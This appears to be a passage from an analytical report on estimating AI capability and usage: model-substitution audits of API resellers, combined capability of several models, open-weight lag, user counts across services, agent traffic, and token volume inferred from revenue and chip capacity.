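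In a trial with models whose identity the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, it would produce about one false alarm among 24 endpoints, too few to explain all 11 mismatches. But in four of the 11, the tool identified a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would have little reason to supply a better model than it had sold, so the tool may have confused some closely related models.

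The most useful result for an estimator is that a model can pass an identity check and still perform much worse than it does on the developer's own API. The tool matched Gemini 2.5 Flash to the right model at all three services, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% there, against 83.82% on Google's API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause, and an identity check alone would have missed the drop. A different model can also score about the same as the advertised one on some tests. At one service, Qwen2.5-7B seemed to be standing in for GPT-4o-mini. It scores within two points of GPT-4o-mini on a science test but 11 points lower on competition mathematics, so an auditor who ran only the science test would have missed the substitution.

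Tests of misuse can mislead in the same way. Under one jailbreak method, answers from the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while those from the three unofficial versions scored about 0.67. An analyst who tested an unofficial version would have underestimated how much Google's own API helps with misuse.

Checks of this kind have become very cheap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, prompt a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, because models differ in the answers they give most often. They send five such prompts to the suspect service 50 times each and compare the answers with a stored set from a trusted source, usually the developer's own API. They tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 recent models for another, and the evidence of substitution was clear even for most models from the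 same family. For the four models with cost estimates, audits reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents each.

A reseller can fail this test while serving the genuine model if it has changed a setting. It can also pass while cheating on all other prompts if it recognises the ones used in the test. An inventory should therefore record the date and type of each check, and the results of a small sample of real tasks run through the same route.

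### What several models can do

Many users can use more than one model, so the best single score, which is the share of tasks that the strongest model solves, may understate what they can do. The union is the share that at least one model solves. Joint performance is the share that models solve when they work together, for example when one writes a program and another corrects it.

The union is at least as large as the largest single share, because all of the best model's successes count towards it, and at most the sum of the shares or 100%, whichever is smaller. Suppose that three models solve 40, 35 and 30 of 100 tasks. If the two weaker models solve only tasks that the best one also solves, the union is 40. If the models overlap as little as possible, they could cover all 100 tasks, because the shares add up to 105.

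A common shortcut is to assume independence, meaning that one model's success on a task doesn't change the chance that another succeeds. The chance that all three fail is then 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.273, and the union is 72.7%. This estimate is usually too high, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others. Suppose that 50 of the 100 tasks are too hard for all three models, and that the models independently solve 80%, 70% and 60% of the rest. Their individual scores are still 40%, 35% and 30%, but the union is now 48.8%.

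Only results for each task show exactly how many tasks the models solve between them. If the three possible pairs of the same three models have 25, 20 and 18 solved tasks in common, and all three models solve 15 of the same tasks, the union is 105 − 63 + 15 = 57. When developers publish only overall percentages, the analyst can only place the union between 40 and 100. A list of the tasks each model solved, even without the questions, is enough to calculate it exactly.

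The overlap can be large. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers the hardest part of the original FrontierMath benchmark, reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. The total could have been anywhere from six to 12, and would have been about 11 if the runs had been independent. Both runs used the same model, so a combined total can grow without a second model.

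A fair test of what other models add compares three models with one attempt each against the best model with three attempts. When GPT-5.4 came out, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* counted 20 Tier 4 problems, or 42%, that some model had solved in at least one run. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 on one setting reached 38%, so all of Epoch's other runs added only about two problems. Other models seemed to add more in an earlier count. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that 57% of FrontierMath problems had been solved by some model in at least one run, while 32 runs of GPT-5 seemed to level off below 50%. Newer models have since passed both counts, but the method still holds.

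In Epoch's official run of five models on the Erdős problems, only Astra solved any. It solved two, so the union of the five models' solutions was also two, the lowest possible given Astra's score. By 29 October, the tracking page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs that month. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it does not measure what a customer could do with the models on sale.

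A union also assumes that someone can tell which answer is right. Lean can check mathematical proofs, but a user who gets three different answers to a medical question may have no way to choose between them, and would then get less capability than the union indicates.

Models working together can complete tasks that none of them can complete alone. If one model can do only the first step of a task and another only the second, the pair may complete it. This applies to harmful tasks too, so it affects estimates of misuse exposure. The models' individual scores don't give an upper limit on what the team can do, so the estimator has to test the team as a separate system, with its own harness and budget.

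### Putting models on one scale

New benchmarks replace old ones so quickly that two models may never have taken the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by estimating one capability number for each model and two numbers for each benchmark, its difficulty and how sharply scores rise with capability. In simplified form, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and steepness a is:

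expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a made-up benchmark with difficulty 140 and steepness 0.1, a model at 150 should score 73% and one at 130 should score 27%. Epoch looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models with no benchmarks in common can then be compared through other models that were tested on both sets. The units are arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not "7% more capable" than one at 140.

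A single index cannot show where a model is strong. Two models with the same index may fail on the same tasks or on different ones, so their index values are not enough to work out the union of the tasks they can complete. A general index also gives little information about a field in which safeguards restrict the model. It depends on the harness and budget used for each score that goes into it, so a change of settings can look like a change of model.

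The choice of tests also affects the measured gap between models. On a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November 2026 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the firm had recently changed its method, and that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests it had added. That part of the gap came from the change in tests.

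### How far behind open-weight models are

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't reliably take them back, so the estimator needs to know how soon open-weight models match closed ones. Analysts usually express this lag in months. They can count the months from when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model came out, or they can divide the gap in points by the rate at which the best models are improving. If the best models gain 15 points a year, an eight-point gap is a lag of a little over six months. The two methods can disagree when progress speeds up or slows down.

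In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch had found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggested that the gap could grow to nine months.

These figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Mozilla's range covers open-weight models as a group, while Epoch's figure compares only GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5. By November, GLM-5.3 was not the strongest open-weight model, and Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Opus 5.5, so the gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed model was probably larger than Epoch's figure. The nine-month figure is a forecast that depends on whether US developers manage to stop Chinese companies from training on their models' outputs. The article also cites tighter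 limits on the chips that Chinese companies can rent.

The article also switches between "Chinese" and "open-weight", though the groups differ. Alibaba's larger Qwen 4 is Chinese but closed, while Inkling 2 Mini is American and open-weight. The lag for Chinese developers is useful for judging export controls, but estimating what people can download requires the lag for open-weight models from any country.

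The lag also varies by subject. Tom's Hardware describes the Chinese models as falling short especially in cybersecurity, so a general figure may understate the gap there. Safeguards can make that gap smaller in practice for an ordinary user, because a developer's classifier can block requests to a hosted model but not to a downloaded one. Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, so for someone without approved access, an open-weight model only has to match Opus 4.8 to be as useful for those requests. It may do so long before it catches up on any general index.

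## Counting users across services without counting them twice

Companies publish many user counts for AI services, but an estimator has to work out what each one measures before comparing or adding them.

### What each unit counts

Weekly and monthly counts include anyone who used the service at least once during that week or month. Counts of registered accounts also include people who no longer use the service. A paying seat is a subscription for one person, but an employer may pay for seats that nobody uses. A business customer is an organisation of any size with an account. In a survey, a user is anyone in the sample who reports using AI, and the surveyor scales the result up to the whole population.

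ChatGPT's totals differ greatly between these units. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活跃用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists OpenAI's published counts. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* adds an estimate from Sensor Tower, a firm that measures app use. The European figure comes from OpenAI's legal disclosure, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

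| Unit | ChatGPT's total | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | Over 1.2 billion | December 2026 | IT之家 |
| Monthly users, outside estimate | About 1.1 billion | May 2026 | The News in Data |
| Monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | About 185.6 million | Average, April to September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Paying customers, consumer and business | Over 100 million | December 2026 | IT之家 |
| Consumer subscribers | Over 50 million | February 2026 | IT之家 |
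| Paying business users | Over 9 million | February 2026 | IT之家 |

The monthly estimate is lower than the weekly count only because it is older. In May, OpenAI's weekly count was probably between the 900 million it reported in February and the billion it reported in August. Sensor Tower's monthly figure is 10% above the top of that range and 22% above the bottom. The gap roughly indicates how many people use ChatGPT in a given month but not every week.

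### Developers' own figures

Developers have the best data on their own services, but they choose which figures to publish and when. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion dates from late September 2026, when it referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". "Collective" could mean the total included other OpenAI products. On 2 November Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, gave the same figure for ChatGPT itself, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

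ChatGPT's weekly user count took about six months to rise from 900 million to a billion, then rose by another 200 million in about two months. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reported that OpenAI lifted the limits on text messages for free accounts in August, which may explain some of that growth. A change in the definition of a weekly user could also produce a sudden rise, so an analyst should check for one before treating the whole increase as new users.

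Asianet Newsable also reported that OpenAI executives had earlier claimed the company's models had a billion users across other companies' products. Someone who used ChatGPT and one of those products could be counted in both billion-user figures.

Other developers report monthly users. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* gives a billion for Google's Gemini app and more than a billion for Meta AI. A stock market filing gave 117 million for xAI's Grok, with no explanation of how it counted people who use Grok inside the social network X.

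### The EU's count

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly EU users over six months. The average covers people who actively view or interact with the service, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe*. OpenAI reports a figure only for ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web.

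That figure was 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. By October 2025 OpenAI was reporting 120.4 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), and for the six months to March 2026 the figure was 159.1 million, according to Search Engine Journal. The latest figure, 185.6 million, is more than four times the 45 million at which a service can face the law's strictest rules. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

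For an estimator, the DSA count has two advantages over a press announcement. It comes out on a regular schedule, so a company can't publish it only when the news is good. A high count also brings extra legal duties, so the company has less reason to exaggerate it.

The count leaves out anyone who used ChatGPT without its search feature, so the number of EU users is probably higher. Some of the growth may have come from ChatGPT searching the web more often for the same people. The figure is a six-month average, so it lags behind current use while the service is growing. The average rose by about 26 million between the last two periods, or 4.4 million a month. If that pace was steady, the number for September alone was nearly 200 million.

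OpenAI says it calculated the figure only to comply with the DSA and warns against relying on it for any other purpose. An analyst can still use it as an approximate minimum for ChatGPT's EU users, but should repeat the warning.

### Surveys of people and firms

A survey of individuals counts people instead of accounts, but the result depends heavily on the question. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* compared several US surveys in late 2025. In one, 37% of people had used AI at work, and in another, 12.6% used it daily. Both figures can be right, because many people use AI only occasionally. Surveys can also miss use that people would rather not admit to or don't recognise as AI, such as reading a summary at the top of a search page.

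The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the largest regular survey of US firms. Its sample has about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, and each panel answers every 12 weeks for a year (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2025). Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argued that this wording confused software companies and missed AI use in finance, sales and customer service. Ramp sells financial software to businesses, so it isn't neutral, but the criticism is reasonable.

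On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in "any business function", and the share of firms reporting AI use nearly doubled to 18%. Poleg, who charts the answers to the two questions as separate series, attributes the jump to the new definition. Joining the two series would wrongly suggest that adoption almost doubled within weeks.

The 18% figure gives a bakery with two employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. Weighting firms by employment raises the share to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. That is the share of employees who work for a firm that uses AI, not the share who use it themselves. The paper also reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms. Some of these firms hadn't adopted AI themselves, so a count of adopters would miss their workers.

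A different survey put adoption at 78% of US firms in the same three months, November 2025 to January 2026. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes the survey, which asked executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries about their use of AI. The survey counted any AI technology, including machine learning for processing data. On average across the four countries, only 41% of firms used language models to generate text, a use much closer to what an estimator would count as frontier AI. Firm size may explain some of the remaining gap, but even the Census Bureau's employment-weighted figure is less than half of 78%.

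The choice of sample can push the figure even higher. A Goldman Sachs survey in August 2026 found that 86% of small businesses used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). All 2,473 respondents had completed the bank's training programme for small businesses, and owners who join such a programme are probably keener than most to try new tools.

### Estimates from app and web traffic

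Firms such as Sensor Tower and Similarweb estimate the use of many services, including those whose developers publish no user counts. Sensor Tower applies one method to every app, so its figures are more useful for comparisons than the companies' own, but its totals are less certain. It estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, 26% below the 900 million Google announced that month. Sensor Tower may have missed people who reach Gemini through other Google products, or Google may have used a looser definition of a user. If Sensor Tower undercounted ChatGPT by a similar amount, the gap between ChatGPT's monthly and weekly users is wider than the 10% to 22% calculated above.

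Sensor Tower estimated that Claude had about 245 million monthly users in May, while Similarweb estimated 157 million in August for the mobile app alone. Anthropic itself reported about 40 million customers in November. The three figures may be compatible if most of Claude's users don't pay and "customers" are mainly those who do, but Anthropic would have to confirm that definition.

Counts of visits also differ from counts of people. Early in 2026, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. In May, Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had only 1.7 times as many monthly users as Gemini. Both can be true if ChatGPT's users come back more often, but an analyst who treated visits as people would greatly overstate ChatGPT's lead in users.

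### Removing the overlap

Many people use more than one AI service. Of the owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who used AI, 86% used chatbots such as ChatGPT and 54% used AI features built into other software, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*. Those shares add up to 140%, so at least 40% of these owners used both.

Suppose three services reach 40%, 25% and 15% of a country's adults. By the same bounds as for models, the share using at least one is between 40%, if everyone who uses the smaller services also uses the largest, and 80%, if nobody uses more than one. If use of each service is independent of the others, the share is about 62%.

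Treating use of each AI service as independent is a poor assumption here because people who like one service are probably more willing than others to try a second. A survey that asks each person about all three services measures the overlap directly. The table gives invented results for 1,000 adults.

| Services used | Adults |
|---|---|
| Only A | 160 |
| Only B | 40 |
| Only C | 20 |
| A and B | 130 |
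| A and C | 50 |
| B and C | 20 |
| All three | 60 |
| None | 520 |

Service A still has 400 users, B has 250 and C has 150, but only 480 people use at least one of them, so the estimate is 48%, give or take about three percentage points for sampling error. The three counts add up to 800, so each user uses 1.67 services on average, and this figure can be used to correct other counts. If the companies' reported user counts for the same country and period add up to 80 million, dividing by 1.67 gives about 48 million people.

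A simpler method is to divide the number of people who use the largest service by the share of all AI users who use it. According to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), 83% of AI users had tried ChatGPT at least once, so in that group, about 1.2 times as many people have ever used AI as have ever tried ChatGPT. This ratio can't be applied to ChatGPT's weekly users, because many people who have tried it don't use it every week.

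Without a worldwide survey of this kind, the global total remains very uncertain. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and perhaps 1.4 billion monthly users, and Google and Meta each report about a billion monthly users for Gemini and Meta AI. Depending on how many people use more than one of these services, the three together could have from 1.4 billion to 3.4 billion monthly users. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of websites, puts the number of regular users of generative AI at 2.5 billion. That figure falls within the range, but the paper doesn't explain how it was calculated.

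All of these calculations treat an account as a person. Someone with one ChatGPT account at work and another at home may count as two weekly users, while a family that shares a login may count as one. Researchers can correct for this by surveying people about how many accounts they use and how many people share each one. If 120 million accounts are active and each user has 1.2 of them on average, about 100 million people use the service.

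Counting a software firm with millions of users as one customer produces an undercount. Those users may not know which model the product runs on, so a survey that asks about Claude or GPT will miss many of them. The estimate needs the product's own user count, and the survey should ask about the product by name, as if it were another service.

### Agents

An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. One customer may run thousands of agents, so the number of users may no longer indicate how much work the models do.

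A report by OpenAI and three US universities measured this effect for OpenAI's agent Codex. At organisations outside OpenAI, about 17% of active users used Codex, but Codex produced 63% of the output tokens, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). The other 83% of users produced at most the remaining 37%, so the average Codex user generated at least eight times as many tokens as the average person who used only ChatGPT. Codex's share of output tokens was 16.5% for individual users and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff, so a conversion from users to tokens for one group would be badly wrong for another.

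Counting requests doesn't solve the problem, because one task can produce dozens of them. Claude Code, for example, splits a programming job into many smaller API calls, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its March Economic Index report.

Token counts have a similar weakness. On OpenRouter, agents use almost 500 tokens for every 100 that people use, according to PPC Land, but more than 85% of the agents' tokens come from cached prompts, which are text the system has already processed and can reuse. Fewer than 75 of the 500 are new. OpenRouter also handles about 1% of the world's AI use, according to SaaStr, and its customers may not be typical.

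Published estimates of agents' share of web traffic range from less than 2% to more than half, mainly because companies define agents differently. Weiss and colleagues wrote in 2026 that "agent traffic" had crossed a threshold, with more than half of internet traffic now non-human. Non-human traffic includes every kind of automated traffic, such as search engines' crawlers. Shrivastava's *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* reports that in June 2026 Cloudflare put bots' share of web requests at 57.5%. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* notes that this figure covers only requests for web pages and leaves out apps and streaming.

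HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) separates agents from other bots. In December 2025, agents and browsers with built-in agents made up 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic the company observed. Crawlers collecting training data made up 74%, and programs fetching current information for AI products made up 24%. However, MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* quotes a HUMAN executive as saying that agents made up about 2% of all the traffic the company saw. Both figures can't be true for the same month, because AI-driven traffic is only part of the total. The report's figure is more reliable because it comes with definitions.

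HUMAN also found that agent traffic had grown by 7,851% in a year, which Fortune (2026) repeated, but that growth started from almost no traffic. Akamai's *AI Pulse* (2026) reports that agent traffic on another large network fell in nearly every industry after the online sales of late November 2025. Web traffic data also leave out much of what agents do, since a programming agent that works overnight on a company's own files may hardly visit a website.

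### Choosing the unit

The right unit to count is whatever the decision will affect. A law with a threshold set in monthly users requires a count of monthly users, even if tokens would better measure how much people rely on the service.

| Decision | Unit | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a service passes a legal threshold | The unit named in the law | Which features count |
| How many people might try to misuse a model | People, with overlap removed | Accounts and services per person |
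| How many customers a developer must vet | Organisations and individual account holders | End users behind each account |
| Whom a suspension would disrupt | Firms, weighted by employment | Products built on the model |
| How much work one customer can do | Agents running at once, and new tokens | Limits on the account |

A single question can require several of these units. Suppose a security firm's 20 engineers run 3,000 agents through one account. The developer has one customer to vet, and 20 people might misuse their access, but someone who stole the firm's login could immediately run 3,000 agents.

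## Inferring volume from revenue and computing capacity

Some decisions depend on the volume of use, measured in requests or tokens, rather than the number of users. Companies publish token totals only occasionally, and usually for only part of their business. For example, the 15 billion tokens a minute that OpenAI announced early in 2026 covered its API but not ChatGPT. Estimators therefore usually have to infer volume from revenue, computing capacity, or the traffic of one company that publishes its figures.

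### Three methods

The revenue method divides what customers paid by the price of a token:

tokens = revenue from metered use / average price per token

Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion in 2025 from customers who pay by usage. At an invented average price of $5 per million tokens, those customers would have bought 760 trillion tokens, and at $2 they would have bought 1,900 trillion.

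The company's accounts show its revenue, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the price. The average price depends on which models customers chose, how much text they sent compared with how much the model wrote, and unpublished discounts. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If those five paid half the price that other customers paid, the real volume would be 25% higher than an estimate that applied the other customers' price to all revenue.

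The formula also leaves out subscribers, who pay the same monthly fee however much they use, and people who pay nothing. Anthropic's subscriptions brought in $789 million in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.38 billion for serving customers. The formula must leave out much more usage for ChatGPT, where more than nine in ten weekly users don't pay.

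The computing method starts from the chips:

tokens per second = chips × share of chips serving users × tokens per second per serving chip

The last term is the hardest to find. It depends on the size of the model, the length of the text and how many requests the chip handles at once, and it has to account for the time when chips sit idle. Analysts count chips in H100 equivalents, which compare each chip's rated calculations per second with those of Nvidia's H100, but two chips with the same rating may produce tokens at different speeds.

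A published token total can help estimate the term. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100 equivalents. About half of OpenAI's computing that year went to serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which implies about 870,000 H100 equivalents for that purpose. OpenAI's API processed 15 billion tokens a minute, or 250 million a second, which is about 290 a second per H100 equivalent. The same chips also served ChatGPT, so the true average was probably higher, although any growth in capacity by the time of the announcement would lower it. The estimate isn't reliable for other developers, because their models may be much larger or smaller.

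The sampling method scales up from traffic that somebody can see:

total tokens = tokens in the sample / sample's share of all tokens

The usual sample is OpenRouter, a routing service that publishes token counts. If it handles 1% of the world's AI use, as SaaStr claims, then a trillion tokens a day there would mean 100 trillion worldwide. If its share is 0.5%, the worldwide total would be 200 trillion. OpenRouter's share also differs between developers, because its customers want to switch easily between models. Its data don't include use of the ChatGPT app or use under a bank's own contract with Anthropic.

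A separate multiplier for each developer is safer than a single one for all. OpenAI's API volume works out to 21.6 trillion tokens a day. If OpenRouter carried 0.1 trillion OpenAI tokens a day (an invented figure), the multiplier would be 216, but only for OpenAI's API. OpenRouter's data are less useful for estimating a world total than for tracking changes in its own customers' behavior and for details such as how much of an agent's text comes from the cache.

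### How much Claude use goes through cloud providers

Cloud providers bill their own customers for Claude, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. In September 2026, Epoch used the fees to estimate in four steps how large this business was in 2025.

1. Anthropic's payments to the cloud providers came to $360 million, or 8% of its revenue of $4.5 billion, according to a press report.
2. The same report said that the providers received about half of the gross margin on these sales, meaning half of what was left after the cost of running the model. If the margin was between 40% and 80%, the providers received between 20% and 40% of the sales.
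3. Dividing $360 million by that share gives the sales. Epoch settled on roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from inference, which is the running of trained models for users.
4. Most of Anthropic's computing budget went to research and training, so Claude on the clouds used only about 10% of its computing.

The range in the second step allows sales of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch's estimate of $1 billion is near the bottom of that range and implies that the providers took 36% and that the gross margin was 72%. The table recalculates the estimate for other shares. Its last column assumes that inference used 45% of Anthropic's computing, as Epoch's percentages imply, and that each dollar of sales needed the same amount of computing on every route.

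| Providers' share of sales | Gross margin implied | Sales through clouds | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Share of its computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | $0.9 billion | 20% | 9% |
| 36% | 72% | $1.0 billion | 22% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | $1.2 billion | 27% | 12% |
| 20% | 40% | $1.8 billion | 40% | 18% |
| 16% (from the prospectus) | 32% | $2.16 billion | 47% | 21% |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, which Reuters saw in late September, a month before Anthropic filed it publicly. Sales through cloud providers were $2.16 billion, more than twice Epoch's figure and above the top of the range. Reuters calculated the fees at about $351 million, so the $360 million was nearly right and the error was in the assumed share.

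The range probably failed because both ends of it assumed too high a margin. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept only 12% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware. The margin must have risen later in the year if the providers really got half of it, but 72% was far too high and even 40% was probably optimistic.

Even the corrected fee of 16% would soon have produced wrong estimates. Sales through cloud providers made up 48% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If nearly all of that went to the cloud providers, they took about 35% of the sales they handled. An analyst who divided $2.7 billion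 by the 2025 rate of 16% would get cloud sales of about $17 billion, more than Anthropic's total revenue.

Sales through cloud providers grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026). An estimate based only on Anthropic's direct customers would now miss almost half of its paid business. The cloud providers' share of tokens could be higher or lower than their share of revenue. If all cloud sales were metered, they made up 57% of Anthropic's metered revenue in 2025, but large customers may have paid less per token than people who bought directly.

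### Estimating capacity twice

Epoch estimated OpenAI's computing capacity separately from electrical power and from spending. OpenAI had disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch assumed that this figure covered only the computing equipment, but allowed a 10% chance that it included cooling and other building loads. It also assumed that OpenAI had the same mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling a few months earlier. It then divided the power by what a server needs per chip and converted the result to H100 equivalents, which gives roughly 900 per megawatt.

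The spending estimate uses a different formula:

H100 equivalents = annual rate of spending / (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

For example, Epoch's figures for Anthropic at the end of 2024, a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year and a price of $1.95 an hour, give about 209,000 H100 equivalents. The spending rate is itself an estimate, because press reports give totals for whole years, and a fast-growing company spends much more in December than in January.

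The two methods gave these results for OpenAI, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Date | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

At the end of 2025, the estimates based on power and spending were only 6% apart. The power figure came from OpenAI and the spending figure from press reports, so the agreement is good evidence that neither figure was badly wrong. A year earlier, the two estimates had differed by about a third, although their intervals overlapped. Epoch prefers the power estimate because it needs fewer assumptions.

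The two methods can agree and still leave out the same capacity. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and Epoch thinks neither OpenAI's power figure nor its cloud bill includes those machines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, gives a rough guess that they would add about 25% to OpenAI's capacity, with 50% as an upper bound. By September, Epoch was treating 25% as the high estimate, which would bring OpenAI's total to nearly 2.2 million.

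For Anthropic, the evidence from power capacity conflicts with the evidence from cloud spending. According to an OpenAI memo to investors, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about 75% of OpenAI's. According to press reports, Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Multiplying OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents by these percentages gives Anthropic 1.3 million based on capacity or 730,000 based on spending.

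Epoch suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, so the chips were running in December but had cost little by then. Its chips may also be cheaper, since many are Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs. The chips may do less work per watt, or the two companies' accounts may cover different things. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in how its investors saw a competitor, though it had no obvious reason to exaggerate Anthropic's capacity.

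Anthropic's accounts support the idea of late growth. Its computing and infrastructure cost $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. If the $6.8 billion for the year measures the same thing, the second half cost about $4.5 billion, nearly twice as much. OpenAI's spending was rising too, so late growth can explain only part of the gap. Anthropic also pays for the computing behind Claude on the clouds, whereas OpenAI doesn't pay for the machines on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models. On a like-for-like basis, Anthropic's spending was therefore less than 42% of OpenAI's, which makes the gap harder to explain.

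A count of chips at known sites points towards the higher estimate. Epoch thinks two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, gave Anthropic between 500,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents of Trainium chips. A total of 730,000 would leave very little room for the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rented in large numbers. Epoch's own estimate of 1.19 million starts from the power figure and allows for Trainium's lower efficiency.

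### From capacity to use

Epoch made similar estimates for three other developers. These are its figures for December 2025.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

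The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch estimated were operating worldwide. Other language models don't account for all of the rest, which also runs systems that recommend videos and advertisements, among much else.

These figures cover the chips a developer uses, which may be very different from the chips it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none. Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It rented many of them to other companies, including Anthropic. Epoch had to guess what share of Google's operating fleet served DeepMind's models and research, and gave an interval of 32% to 67%. Crediting all of Google's chips to Gemini would overstate its capacity by a factor of about three and double-count the chips that Anthropic rents.

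Research and training also use much of the capacity, and the share left for serving customers can change quickly. Serving customers accounted for at most 44% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, even though revenue had risen fourteenfold. Multiplying the 2026 fleet by the 2025 share would overstate the number of chips serving customers by about 60%.

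### How accounting changes the answer

When a customer spends $100 on an Anthropic model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's fee as an expense. For a $100 sale by Microsoft, OpenAI recorded only its own share, which was $20. Accounting rules allow both treatments. Anthropic regards itself as the principal, the company responsible for delivering the service, whereas OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to The Decoder.

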